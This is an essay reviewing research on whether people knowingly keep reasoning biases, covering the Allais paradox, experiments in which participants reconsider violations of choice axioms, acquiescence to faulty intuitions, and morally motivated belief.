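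Someone who is free to choose people's goals, environment and mental limits after seeing their answers can make almost any mistake look like the best those people could have done. Several such defences are possible here. People may have taken the shorter option to mean support for unwed mothers without the cuts. They may have thought an unpaid questionnaire wasn't worth much effort, or they may have been judging which story was most coherent, which is a useful skill in ordinary life.

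The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls theorists who always find such a defence Panglossians, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes everything is for the best. In 2000 he and Richard West proposed a way to test these defences. If the most common answer to a puzzle is sensible given how people understand the question, then people with more mental ability should give it at least as often as others do. On many of the classic puzzles, students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, were more likely to give the textbook answer. On some others they weren't, so the test doesn't automatically support the textbook answer.

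A defender of resource rationality can reply that thinking takes able students less effort, so more of it is worthwhile for them. That may be right, but the defender is then justifying only the decision to keep the bias, having accepted that the textbook answer is better and that other people would presumably want it too if it took no effort.

Commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article, including Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford, complain that researchers have no principled way to decide which mental limits to assume. Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers should measure limits such as memory and processing speed independently, and judge a model by how well it predicts findings it wasn't designed to explain. They concede that this is difficult, and that in practice researchers often estimate the limits from behaviour. Until someone has measured the limits, they say, a heuristic derived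 from them can't serve as a standard for how people ought to reason.

Some of the researchers' results could have gone against them, and some did. In simple judgments about moving dots, people gather more evidence than is worthwhile under the model. In planning tasks, people made the choice that was best under the model about 55 per cent of the time, and achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent. A computer search also found a previously undescribed heuristic for choosing among bets when the stakes are low and one outcome is much likelier than the rest. The person looks only at what each bet pays in that outcome and takes the first one that pays enough. A later experiment found people using this heuristic on the kind of problem for which the search had selected it. This is good evidence against the charge, because the researchers had derived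 the method before they looked for people using it.

Lieder and Griffiths are less convincing about beliefs that rarely affect what people do. They say that evolution and learning put little pressure on such beliefs, so people can hold badly mistaken views about astronomy and still be resource-rational. That is plausible, but it lets a defender of resource rationality count accurate beliefs as well adapted and inaccurate ones as not worth improving.

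Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same complaint about the other side. Psychologists have used "representativeness", the idea that people judge probability by similarity, to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of successful shots to continue. Because representativeness is used to explain both expectations, it doesn't rule out either one. They propose specifying a heuristic as an exact series of steps, so that anyone can work out in advance what it predicts and where it will fail.

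A person can hold herself to the same standard. Before her next 1,000 comparisons, a reviewer who trusts her first impressions could write down a prediction that users will side with her first impression more often than not when a second reading disagrees with it. If they don't, she can still keep the habit, but she will need a different reason for it.

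## Do people keep their choices after the error is explained?

Researchers have run versions of Gilboa's test since the 1960s. They point out that someone's choices break a rule of rational choice, explain the rule, and let her choose again. Many of these experiments are based on two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put to the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1952. Savage decided that his first answers had been an error, but Allais thought a rational person could give them.

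### The sure-thing principle and Allais's gambles

Savage called his rule the sure-thing principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount his example in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020). A businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it now, without knowing who will win.

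Savage used this idea to support a formal axiom. If two options lead to the same result in some event, then changing that result identically for both shouldn't change which option a person prefers. Experimenters usually call the axiom the sure-thing principle too.

Allais's gambles test it. Suppose someone will draw one ticket from 100, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
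|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

A person first chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage expected many of his readers to pick 1 and 4. He explained that Gamble 1 guarantees half a million dollars, so even a small risk of getting nothing seems too much to accept. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly the same chance of winning, so the bigger prize in Gamble 4 looks better.

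This combination violates the sure-thing principle. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she picks, so they shouldn't affect her decision. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. So she should pick either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

Expected utility theory, which Savage was defending, gives the same answer. On this theory a person assigns each outcome a value, u, weights it by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. If nothing has a value of zero, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

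u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse. No set of values can produce both preferences, however cautious the person is.

### Savage's correction and Allais's refusal

Allais showed Savage the gambles during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, and Savage picked Gambles 1 and 4. He later laid them out as a draw of numbered tickets and saw that both choices depended on whether he would rather have $500,000 or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000 if the ticket were between 1 and 11. He preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt an intuitive attraction to his first answers.

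Savage couldn't tell which of his choices to change just from knowing that they conflicted. He could have restored consistency just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He decided by thinking about the prizes, and someone else might have decided the other way. An economist who sees only that two choices conflict therefore can't tell which is the mistake. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage did correct an error by his own standards, but that his example doesn't entitle economists to correct other people's choices for them.

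Economists later treated the gambles mainly as evidence of how people behave, but Mongin (2018) shows in *The Allais Paradox* that Allais meant them as an argument about "the rational man", not "the real man". Allais claimed that very prudent people would choose 1 and 4. He didn't think they were confused, because some of them, he said, knew probability theory well.

The two men disagreed about whether certainty can matter for its own sake. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a fortune she could have had for certain. If she takes Gamble 4 and draws the same ticket, she has given up only an 11 per cent chance of one. A follower of Savage could reply that if this difference matters to her, it should be counted as part of the outcome. Winning nothing in Gamble 2 would then be a different outcome from winning nothing in Gamble 4, and choosing Gambles 1 and 4 would break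 no rule. But if people can redescribe the outcomes whenever they dislike what the principle implies, it rules out very little.

Allais hoped experiments could help. Mongin takes Allais's phrase "the experimental definition of rationality" to mean that researchers should first identify rational people, then see which rules those people accept on reflection. This test would be fair only if researchers could identify rational people without counting obedience to Savage's rule as a sign of rationality.

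### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed violations of several such rules with the people who had committed them, and let them change their answers. In such conversations, it is hard to tell whether someone is persuaded or is going along with the experimenter. In 1974 Tversky and another psychologist, Paul Slovic, gave people written arguments instead. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, more people broke the principle than obeyed it. But the study had only 29 participants, and the money was imaginary.

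Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. The two choices had the same structure as Allais's, with tickets 26 to 100 paying the same under either option. The instructions said that there were no right answers and that nobody had to follow the economists' suggestions.

| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obeyed it at first, then read Allais's argument | 54 | 33 |
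| Broke it at first, then read Savage's argument | 32 | 28 |

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had broken the principle to obey it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now broke it, 31 of them by adopting the pattern Allais defended. The number of violators therefore went from 60 to 61, about 41 per cent of the group both times.

The total doesn't show that the kind of violation changed. Some people chose the reverse of Allais's pattern, which in Savage's version means picking Gambles 2 and 3. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for this reverse pattern. The two patterns were about equally common at first, but afterwards 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Half of the 32 people who switched to following the principle had started with the reverse pattern, so Savage's argument worked partly by changing choices that had no known defence.

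Allais's argument changed more people's choices than Savage's did, but not a larger share of them. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36 per cent) switched from obeying the principle to his pattern. At most 42 people had chosen his pattern and then read Savage's argument, and 16 of them (at least 38 per cent) switched to obeying the principle. Humphrey and Kruse think Allais's argument was more persuasive because they compare the 31 with the 16.

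Some people may have switched for no reason. Everyone in the experiment read an argument, so there is no way to tell how many would have changed their answers just because they were asked again. This matters most for the reverse pattern, because someone who showed it only by ticking a box carelessly probably won't show it the second time, whatever she reads in between.

Pressure to please the experimenter is a smaller worry. If people were just doing as they were told, the two arguments should have led equal shares of their readers to switch, but 53 per cent switched after reading Savage's and only 36 per cent after reading Allais's. Kruse also found in a separate experiment that people who read both arguments were as likely to switch as people who read only the argument against their choice.

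### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, a series of general rules for choosing between gambles, with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between actual gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw any conflict between a rule and their choices side by side, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Every stage could affect their pay.

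One of the rules was independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. It requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives her B with the same probability and C otherwise. Someone who picks Gambles 1 and 4 breaks both principles, though they aren't mathematically equivalent, and Mongin notes that early decision theorists often confused them.

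Eighty-three per cent of participants chose the independence rule, and 75 per cent of those then broke it at least once. Wanting to follow a rule didn't seem to help people follow it. Across the six main rules, people who had chosen a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who hadn't.

This is how people dealt with the conflicts over independence, in the laboratory and in a later online experiment with 500 people. The percentages are shares of conflicts, and one person could have several:

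| Rule the person had chosen | Conflicts | Left the conflict | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 34% | 16% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 31% | 24% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 31% | 22% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck emphasise that people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule usually changed their choices. Across all six rules, people changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret this as people correcting mistakes, much as Savage would have.

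For independence, though, the most common response was to change nothing. In almost half of the laboratory conflicts, participants had said they wanted the rule to choose for them and had seen that their choices broke it, but they kept both the rule and the choices. This looks very much like knowingly keeping a bias.

Tiredness may partly explain why people left conflicts unresolved. They left 31 per cent unresolved the first time a given rule came up and 40 per cent the last time, though that gap could easily be chance. In another version, where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Doing nothing was also the easiest option in the laboratory. Online, people had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they wanted the choices it would make for them, but they still left 40 per cent of conflicts unresolved.

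Some people who kept both a rule and a choice that broke it may have been making an exception to the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention an argument by Gilboa and two colleagues that a person can accept a rule in general and also a choice that breaks it, without having to give up either. The experiment had people accept or reject each rule as a whole, so someone who thought independence was right nearly everywhere but wrong about this gamble could show this only by keeping both the rule and the choice.

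Others may not have known how to get from the rule to a new choice. The philosopher John Broome argues that believing that rationality requires something doesn't by itself give a person a way of reasoning towards it. Savage could reason about his choice using the eleven tickets, but a participant shown coloured circles and a note that the rule favoured the other gamble might accept the explanation and still not want to switch.

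The last row of the table fits less well with the idea that people were correcting mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to check that people weren't just agreeing with every rule they were shown. Few people chose these opposites in the laboratory. But among people online who chose the opposite of independence and then broke it, about the same share changed their choices to follow it as did so for independence itself. People may simply have been making their choices match whichever rule they had picked.

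When their choices conflicted with independence, people who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, dropped independence in 30 per cent of cases and changed their choices in 27 per cent. People who scored below average dropped it in 17 per cent and changed their choices in 36 per cent. By the reasoning Stanovich and West used in their test of Panglossian defences, if breaking independence is plainly a mistake, better reasoners should have sided with it more often.

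### Two studies from 2026

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They asked whether people who broke a rule they had chosen were more likely to change their choices to follow it than people who broke its opposite. This was clearly true for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C to pick A again when C is removed. A separate rule, called independence, showed no such effect.

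A further online experiment, with 451 people, tested only the rule on irrelevant alternatives. People changed an average of 21 per cent of the choices that broke the rule, and 7 per cent of those that broke its opposite. This supports the idea that people see violations of the rule as mistakes, though they left most of those choices unchanged. However, 78 per cent chose the rule and 51 per cent chose its opposite, so at least 29 per cent chose both, which raises doubts about whether people understood the rules.

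Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people don't correct violations of independence. People may reject the rule, or they may find it so complicated, because it involves mixing gambles together, that they can't see they have broken it even when someone shows them. A person who rejects independence after thinking about it endorses her choices, but a person who doesn't understand the rule has no view about it.

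In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Nielsen and Rehbeck from a similar experiment in Bonn. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Their main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. About a quarter of the cases were clear violations of one kind or the other, and 70 per cent of those were intentional.

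One of the four rules was branch independence, the part of the sure-thing principle that Allais's gambles test. Under this rule, if two gambles share a prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both shouldn't change which gamble a person prefers. Of the 64 clear violations, 58 were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested the same rule with a single pair of questions. They found 22 conflicts between people's choices and the rule. In 55 per cent of these, people changed their choices to fit the rule, and nobody simply dropped the rule.

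### Why the results differ so much

Much of the gap comes from which participants the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck invited people to reconsider only if they had first chosen a rule and then broken it. This excludes people who disliked the rule from the start, who are the most likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of branch independence violations that were intentional fell from 91 to 62.5 per cent, and mistakes were no longer significantly less common than intentional violations.

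They also found that far fewer people wanted the rule, 40 per cent compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. They had left out the opposite and meaningless rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in, suspecting that these made the main rules look better. They had also described the rules more precisely and called them "choice assistants". Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference, and the experiment wasn't set up to separate their effects.

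An abstract rule may also appeal to people because it doesn't show what following it involves. People who see the rule as coloured circles don't have to consider giving up a guaranteed half-million dollars. Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, explained the principle using the choices people had just made, and also presented Allais's position. People who accept the principle under those conditions have at least seen what following it requires. But they have accepted it only for that pair of gambles, while Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people accept a rule in general.

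The way researchers display the gambles can create violations or remove them. Herweg and colleagues offered people this choice, with the chance of each column at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gamble A is better by any ordinary standard. Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but A has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58 per cent for B. But in the last column A pays nothing and B pays €30, so someone who hates regret might choose B. Given two problems of this kind, 52 per cent of people chose the worse gamble at least once. The researchers then gave the same problems to another 112 people, listing only each gamble's prizes and the total chance of each, and nobody chose the worse gamble.

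Herweg and colleagues see regret as a reason a sensible person might choose B. Many people may also not have added up the columns. Both probably happened, since 55 per cent of the clear violations of this rule were mistakes by their definition, a much higher share than for the other three rules. For those three, the plainer display made little difference to the share of clear violations that were intentional.

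The word "intentional" is stronger than their evidence. In about 70 per cent of the cases they class as intentional, the person declined the rule both at the beginning and at the end. She may have deliberately kept her choices after understanding the error. But she may also have turned down the choice assistant because she preferred to choose for herself, even if its advice was good, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything. Her silence is no better evidence of consent than that of the reviewer who read her statistics and shrugged.

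### Endorsement, misunderstanding or a different norm

A person who understands Savage's argument, keeps Gambles 1 and 4, and says that certainty is worth paying for has endorsed her choices. Like Stich and Nisbett's cognitive rebel, she rejects the norm she has broken. The 17 people in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment who chose Allais's pattern both before and after reading Savage's argument may have endorsed their choices in the same way.

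Understanding a rule and still refusing it makes more sense when the rule is plainly open to question. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez's *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games* used a similar design with two games, each played by 450 people. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both betray than if both cooperate. The rule told people to choose the option that paid them more regardless of what the other player did. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most departures from such rules were preferences, not mistakes. A player who wants both players to do well has an obvious reason to break the rule, even after hearing it explained again.

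A person who never understood the explanation will also keep her choices, and Gilboa's test would count those choices as rational for her. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who answered more comprehension questions correctly were more likely to choose independence and less likely to choose its opposite. So at least some of the people who rejected independence, or chose its opposite, had probably misread it. The fact that a person keeps her choices is evidence of what she values only once someone has checked that she can explain the rule.

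The people who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it come closest to knowingly keeping a bias, but we learn the least about them from these experiments. Herweg and colleagues categorized them as "other". Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment let them resolve the conflict with almost no effort, by asking for the choices the rule would make and then picking among the combinations it allowed. A person who was only saving effort should have accepted this option. Turning it down could mean that she approved of her original choices despite the rule. But people turned it down about as often when they had chosen the opposite of independence, which suggests that many weren't paying much attention. An experimenter could learn more by asking each of them why.

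No one defends the reviewer's bias as Allais defended the choices in his paradox. It is more like the reverse pattern in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, which most people gave up when they read the argument against it. But those people only had to tick a different box for one choice in front of them, while the reviewer would have to judge the next 1,000 pairs differently without knowing which of her verdicts the order would otherwise decide.

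## Do people approve of reasoning they admit is faulty?

A person can approve of a bias in her reasoning only if she thinks she has it, and people are often reluctant to think so. They see more bias in others than in themselves, which the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues call the bias blind spot. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) describes research in which people admitted that they had been biased in the past but denied that they were biased now.

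The reviewer can reasonably say of any one verdict that order probably made no difference to it. But if she says that order had no effect on each of her 580 verdicts for the first answer, she has denied the bias altogether, even though she accepts it as a fact about her statistics. She isn't keeping the bias knowingly in the full sense, so her keeping it shows little about whether she approves of it.

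Some people notice an error in their reasoning and go along with it, and others say that a bias influenced them and that it should have. Many psychologists, however, have thought that nearly all biases survive because people don't notice them. On this view, which Cusimano and Lombrozo call the objectivity illusion, people think that only evidence can justify a belief, so they try to remove any bias they notice. If they are right, hardly anyone approves of reasoning they admit is faulty, and telling people about their biases should usually help.

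### Knowing the odds and following the feeling

*Believing What We Do Not Believe* (Risen, 2016) starts with superstition, which is common even among intelligent and emotionally stable adults. Someone who touches wood may know that it does nothing. Researchers who use dual-process models, in which slow thinking checks fast intuition, often assume that a person who detects an error will correct it. Risen treats detecting and correcting as separate steps, and calls it "acquiescing" when a person recognises that her intuition is wrong but follows it anyway.

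Walco and Risen, in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, tested for this using three criteria:

1. People have a faulty intuition about the world.
2. They acknowledge that it is irrational.
3. They follow it anyway, even when that is costly.

The cost matters because someone who follows a hunch when two options are equally good is only breaking a tie.

In an early version of the research, 201 people chose between two trays of marbles and won $3 if they drew a red one. One group chose between a tray with 10 red marbles among 100, a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a tray with 1 red marble among 9, an 11 per cent chance. The tray with ten red marbles tends to feel luckier. A comparison group chose between 1 red marble in 10 and 1 in 9, where the worse tray has no such appeal. Of the 201, 190 correctly said which tray was the rational choice. Among those 190, Walco and Risen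 found a gap between the two groups' choices, but chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in six, and they called the result only suggestive.

The envelope experiment gave clearer results. Walco and Risen told 150 people that one of three envelopes contained $5. Some guessed which one it was, wrote their name on it, and could then exchange it for both of the others. The rest chose between one random envelope and the other two. Two envelopes are twice as likely as one to contain the money, so choosing one costs $1.67 on average. Among the 118 people who knew that two envelopes were better, those who had written their name on an envelope were more likely to choose just one.

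In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A player with 13 against a dealer's 4 tends to feel that she should take another card, although she should stand (take no more cards). Walco and Risen compared this hand with one where standing was better by the same margin and also felt right. Of 197 players, 190 correctly identified the rational choice, but these players still made the worse choice much more often when it matched their intuition.

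The published version of *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* adds a decision for an American football coach whose team has a narrow lead and one attempt left to gain four yards. The coach can have the team try, or punt, which means kicking the ball to the other side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, a *New York Times* analysis found that teams were 9 per cent more likely to win if they tried. Walco and Risen gave 205 people this decision and told them the chances of winning. Of these, 81 felt that punting was better but recognised that the odds favoured trying. More than half of those 81, or at least a fifth of all 205, still chose to punt. Across the four experiments, between 30 and just over 50 per cent of people with a faulty intuition acquiesced.

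The share of football players who admitted error is weaker evidence than it looks. A fan can agree that the statistics favour going for it over punting and still think that this game is different. Walco suggests that people may be more likely to acquiesce when they can tell themselves something like this. But if they believe this game is different, they haven't conceded that punting is a mistake here. The blackjack players had less room for this excuse, because Walco and Risen asked them what would give the best chance of winning that particular hand.

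Even someone who fully accepts the odds may care about more than winning. On average, choosing the worse tray costs about three cents, which might be a fair price for the fun of having ten winners to aim at. Someone who gave up her own envelope and then saw $5 come out of it might feel much worse than if she had just guessed wrong. Walco thinks people give in when ignoring their intuition seems worse than ignoring reason. A person who acquiesces by keeping her envelope to avoid regret may therefore think she has made the best choice overall. Another may acquiesce while thinking she ought to swap, which would be akrasia.

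Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi, in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* (2021), ran four further studies using ratios and base rates (the proportions of different kinds of people in a group). People gave an intuitive answer, then a reasoned one, then a final one. In all four, some went back to their intuition after acknowledging the rational answer. How likely they were to do this depended partly on the details of the problem and on how reflective they were.

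Going back to an earlier answer isn't always a mistake in a base-rate problem. Suppose a researcher picks someone at random from a room of 95 accountants and 5 actors, and that person is flamboyant and fond of attention. Accountants outnumber actors 19 to 1, so "actor" is the better answer if the description fits actors more than 19 times as often as it fits accountants. A person who sticks with "actor" may have reconsidered how strong the description is as evidence.

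### When a correction takes work

Choosing the better tray takes no more work than choosing the worse one, so saving effort doesn't explain these results. In *Rationally Irrational*, Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) tested what happens when a correction does take work, using riddles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. When asked the fifth daughter's name, many people say Nunu, but the answer is Mary.

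In an experiment with 1,452 people, the researchers pointed out each wrong answer, explained the mistake and let people switch to the right answer. On average, people who only had to select the other answer corrected 95 per cent of their errors. Those who had to sort ten words into categories for each correction, which took about a minute, corrected 84 per cent. A third group did the same sorting but earned 20p per correction, and corrected 94 per cent.

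In an earlier experiment with similar explanations, people gave their reasons for leaving errors uncorrected. When there was no sorting task, their main reason was that they didn't think their answer had been wrong. They had heard the explanation but hadn't accepted it, so they weren't knowingly keeping an error. People who faced the sorting task were more likely to say that correcting would take too much time or mental effort. They resemble the reviewer who is saving effort, since they endorsed leaving the error in place but not the answer itself.

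People gave up a wrong answer to a riddle far more readily than they gave up a decision to punt. This may be because the wrong answer, "Nunu", loses its appeal once someone has seen the trick. The tray with ten red marbles still looks lucky to someone who has worked out the odds, and drawing from it sometimes wins.

### Approving of intuition

An acquiescer might defend herself by saying that some decisions should come from the gut. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo recall that Charles Darwin wrote out the arguments for and against marrying, which strikes some modern readers as the wrong way to decide. In their experiments, people recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. When Oktar and Lombrozo varied how much it mattered to be true to oneself, participants changed their views on how large a role intuition should have.

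Someone who rents a flat because it feels like home, though her own list of pros and cons favours another, could approve of how she chose. Approval is less plausible when people try to draw a red marble from a tray they know has worse odds. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich had people rate everyday choices, such as ordering a main course or picking a college, and found that they recommended relying on reason when they thought they could judge the results objectively. The chance of drawing a red marble can be judged objectively, so people who take the worse tray are probably breaking a rule they would accept for that kind of choice. That suggests weakness more than approval, but it is only an inference, because the people in the study weren't rating occasions when they had followed an intuition they knew was wrong.

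In *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, 807 people made hypothetical decisions and then rated how rational their own decisions were. How irrational they considered going against their own value judgment depended on what they had decided to do. The researchers suspect that it matters whether the person thinks she ought to do the act. If they are right, someone can go against her judgment of what is best without condemning herself very strongly, provided she thinks she had some duty to act as she did.

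### Beliefs that people think they ought to hold

Cusimano and Lombrozo tested whether people approve of biased reasoning about beliefs with moral value. They call reasoning biased when it depends on something unrelated to the belief's accuracy, such as whether holding the belief is respectful. In their first two surveys, 347 people said whether they believed claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified food is safe. They also said how far their evidence supported each claim and whether believing it would benefit them or others. In one survey, people assessed their evidence by imagining that they presented all of it to a perfectly objective listener and estimating what the listener would conclude.

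People believed a claim 90 per cent of the time when they thought their evidence favoured it, and 17 per cent of the time when they didn't. But in the fifth of cases where they saw the most moral value in believing, they believed 43 per cent of the claims they didn't think their evidence favoured. Common examples were that people have free will and that animals suffer in the same way as humans. The rate didn't rise in the same way for beliefs that would only make life easier or make a person more popular.

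Cusimano and Lombrozo included cases where the evidence was evenly balanced, so these people weren't necessarily believing against it. Someone who believes in free will but thinks the arguments for and against it are equally strong has gone beyond her evidence without contradicting it. People's approval was also fairly mild, as they rated how justified they were at 4.92 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

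Their next study tested whether people notice a moral bias as it happens. It used two real studies from the 1990s on tipping in Houston restaurants, which had very similar methods. One found that white customers tipped more than ethnic-minority customers, and the other found no difference. Each of 1,070 people read about one of the two, and learned either its results or only its aim.

People who learned that the first study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 from those who knew only its aims. Learning the second study's results made almost no difference to its rating. Earlier beliefs don't seem to explain this, because people in a pilot survey had guessed, without much confidence, that Black customers tipped less.

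Participants then rated how much they had been influenced by their views about whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by race. The average was 4.24 out of 7 in the group that learned of a racial difference, 3.59 among those who knew only the aims of the same research, and 3.40 among those who learned there was no difference. So the group that showed the bias also reported more of it. Overall, 74 per cent of participants said these views had influenced them the right amount.

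The 74 per cent figure doesn't show how many people approved of being biased, because it covers all four groups and only one of them showed the bias. Someone who said that her views hadn't influenced her at all could also call this the right amount of influence, and she would be approving of her impartiality. Better evidence of approval is that the biased group was, on average, no less content with its reasoning than the others. In two later experiments, Cusimano and Lombrozo looked separately at people who said their reasoning was as it should be, and still found both the bias and awareness of it.

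People might also have claimed to be influenced by respect because saying so sounds good. Cusimano and Lombrozo doubt this, partly because people's answers were unrelated to a measure of how much they wanted to make a good impression. They add that people who learned of a racial difference didn't report more influence from concerns about respect between the sexes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since someone who wanted to seem respectful after reading about race would naturally talk about respect between races.

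In the third study, 70 per cent of people accepted the finding of no racial difference, but only 53 per cent accepted the finding of a difference. Most of the 700 participants showed the usual blind spot, thinking that respect had influenced others more than themselves. Those who didn't accept the racial difference rated themselves and others about equally. But many of them may have had ordinary reasons for doubt. Since 30 per cent of people didn't accept even the morally comfortable finding, perhaps two-thirds of those who didn't accept the uncomfortable one would have doubted it anyway.

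The last study concerned puberty blockers for teenagers with gender dysphoria. Each of 800 people read one of two results from a Dutch study: that the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved, or that their gender dysphoria hadn't. People who worried more about teenagers having treatment and regretting it were less likely to accept the first result and more likely to accept the second, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier opinions. People who worried more about teenagers missing treatment they needed showed the opposite pattern. Both groups tended to say these worries had influenced them, and about three-quarters of participants said each worry had had the right amount of influence.

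This may not be faulty reasoning. An engineer wants stronger evidence before declaring a bridge safe than before closing it, because a collapse is much worse than an unnecessary closure. Her reasoning is faulty only if her fear of a collapse changes how likely she thinks one is. Participants had to say whether they believed the result, disbelieved it or were withholding judgment, so some may have assessed the evidence fairly but set a high standard for accepting the result.

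### Conceding a fault and approving of it

Neither Walco and Risen's experiments nor Cusimano and Lombrozo's show anyone both admitting that their reasoning was faulty and approving of it. Walco and Risen's participants admitted that their intuition was wrong, but nobody asked them whether they were content to follow it. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants approved of how morality had influenced them, but they didn't say that this made their reasoning faulty.

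The people who approved of their moral bias are a little like Stich and Nisbett's cognitive rebel, who rejects the experts' rule, but they don't reject the rule that beliefs should follow evidence. In one of Cusimano and Lombrozo's surveys, people divided up the reasons for their beliefs, assigning an average of 59 per cent to evidence and 16 per cent to moral reasons. People seem to accept the rule in general and make exceptions where they think something else matters more.

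Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that people may also want to keep an irrational intuition when it seems to have moral benefits. Suppose a woman refuses to discuss her sick friend's funeral because she feels as if talking about it would make him die. She knows it wouldn't, but she thinks the feeling is part of being loyal to him. She could approve of the intuition for its loyalty while admitting that it is inaccurate.

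The reviewer has no such second standard. Reading one answer first has no moral value, and it would be odd for her to say that favouring that answer expresses her true self. The people in these experiments she most resembles, if any, are those who knew the odds and followed their intuition, but it is still unknown whether they approved of doing so.

An experimenter could test this by offering to remove the bias. After someone picks the tray with ten winners over the one with better odds, the experimenter could ask whether she would like the better odds to feel luckier from now on. If she says yes, she rejects the intuition she just followed. If she says no, the experimenter would have to ask why, because she may enjoy the feeling or trust it in other situations. With people who approve of a moral bias, the experimenter would instead ask whether they think it makes their beliefs less accurate.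 Someone who says it does, but would keep it even if losing it would leave her just as respectful and kind, would be endorsing a bias she admits is a fault.

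## Can a known bias be removed, and at what cost?

Asking someone whether she would accept an effortless cure for a bias is a useful test of whether she endorses it, but nobody can give her one. Real remedies take time and usually remove only part of a bias. We can learn little from the fact that she still has the bias if no remedy would have worked, but more if she passed up one that takes five seconds.

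### Why knowing isn't enough

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and that telling them about this "hindsight bias" did little to reduce it. Warnings did no better against overconfidence, which he also studied. In 1982 he proposed four kinds of remedy: teaching people that a bias exists, teaching them its direction, giving them feedback, and giving them longer training with coaching. *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), by Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, combined all four. The reviewer has had the first two, since she knows that she favours the first answer, but she gets no feedback on which of her verdicts were wrong.

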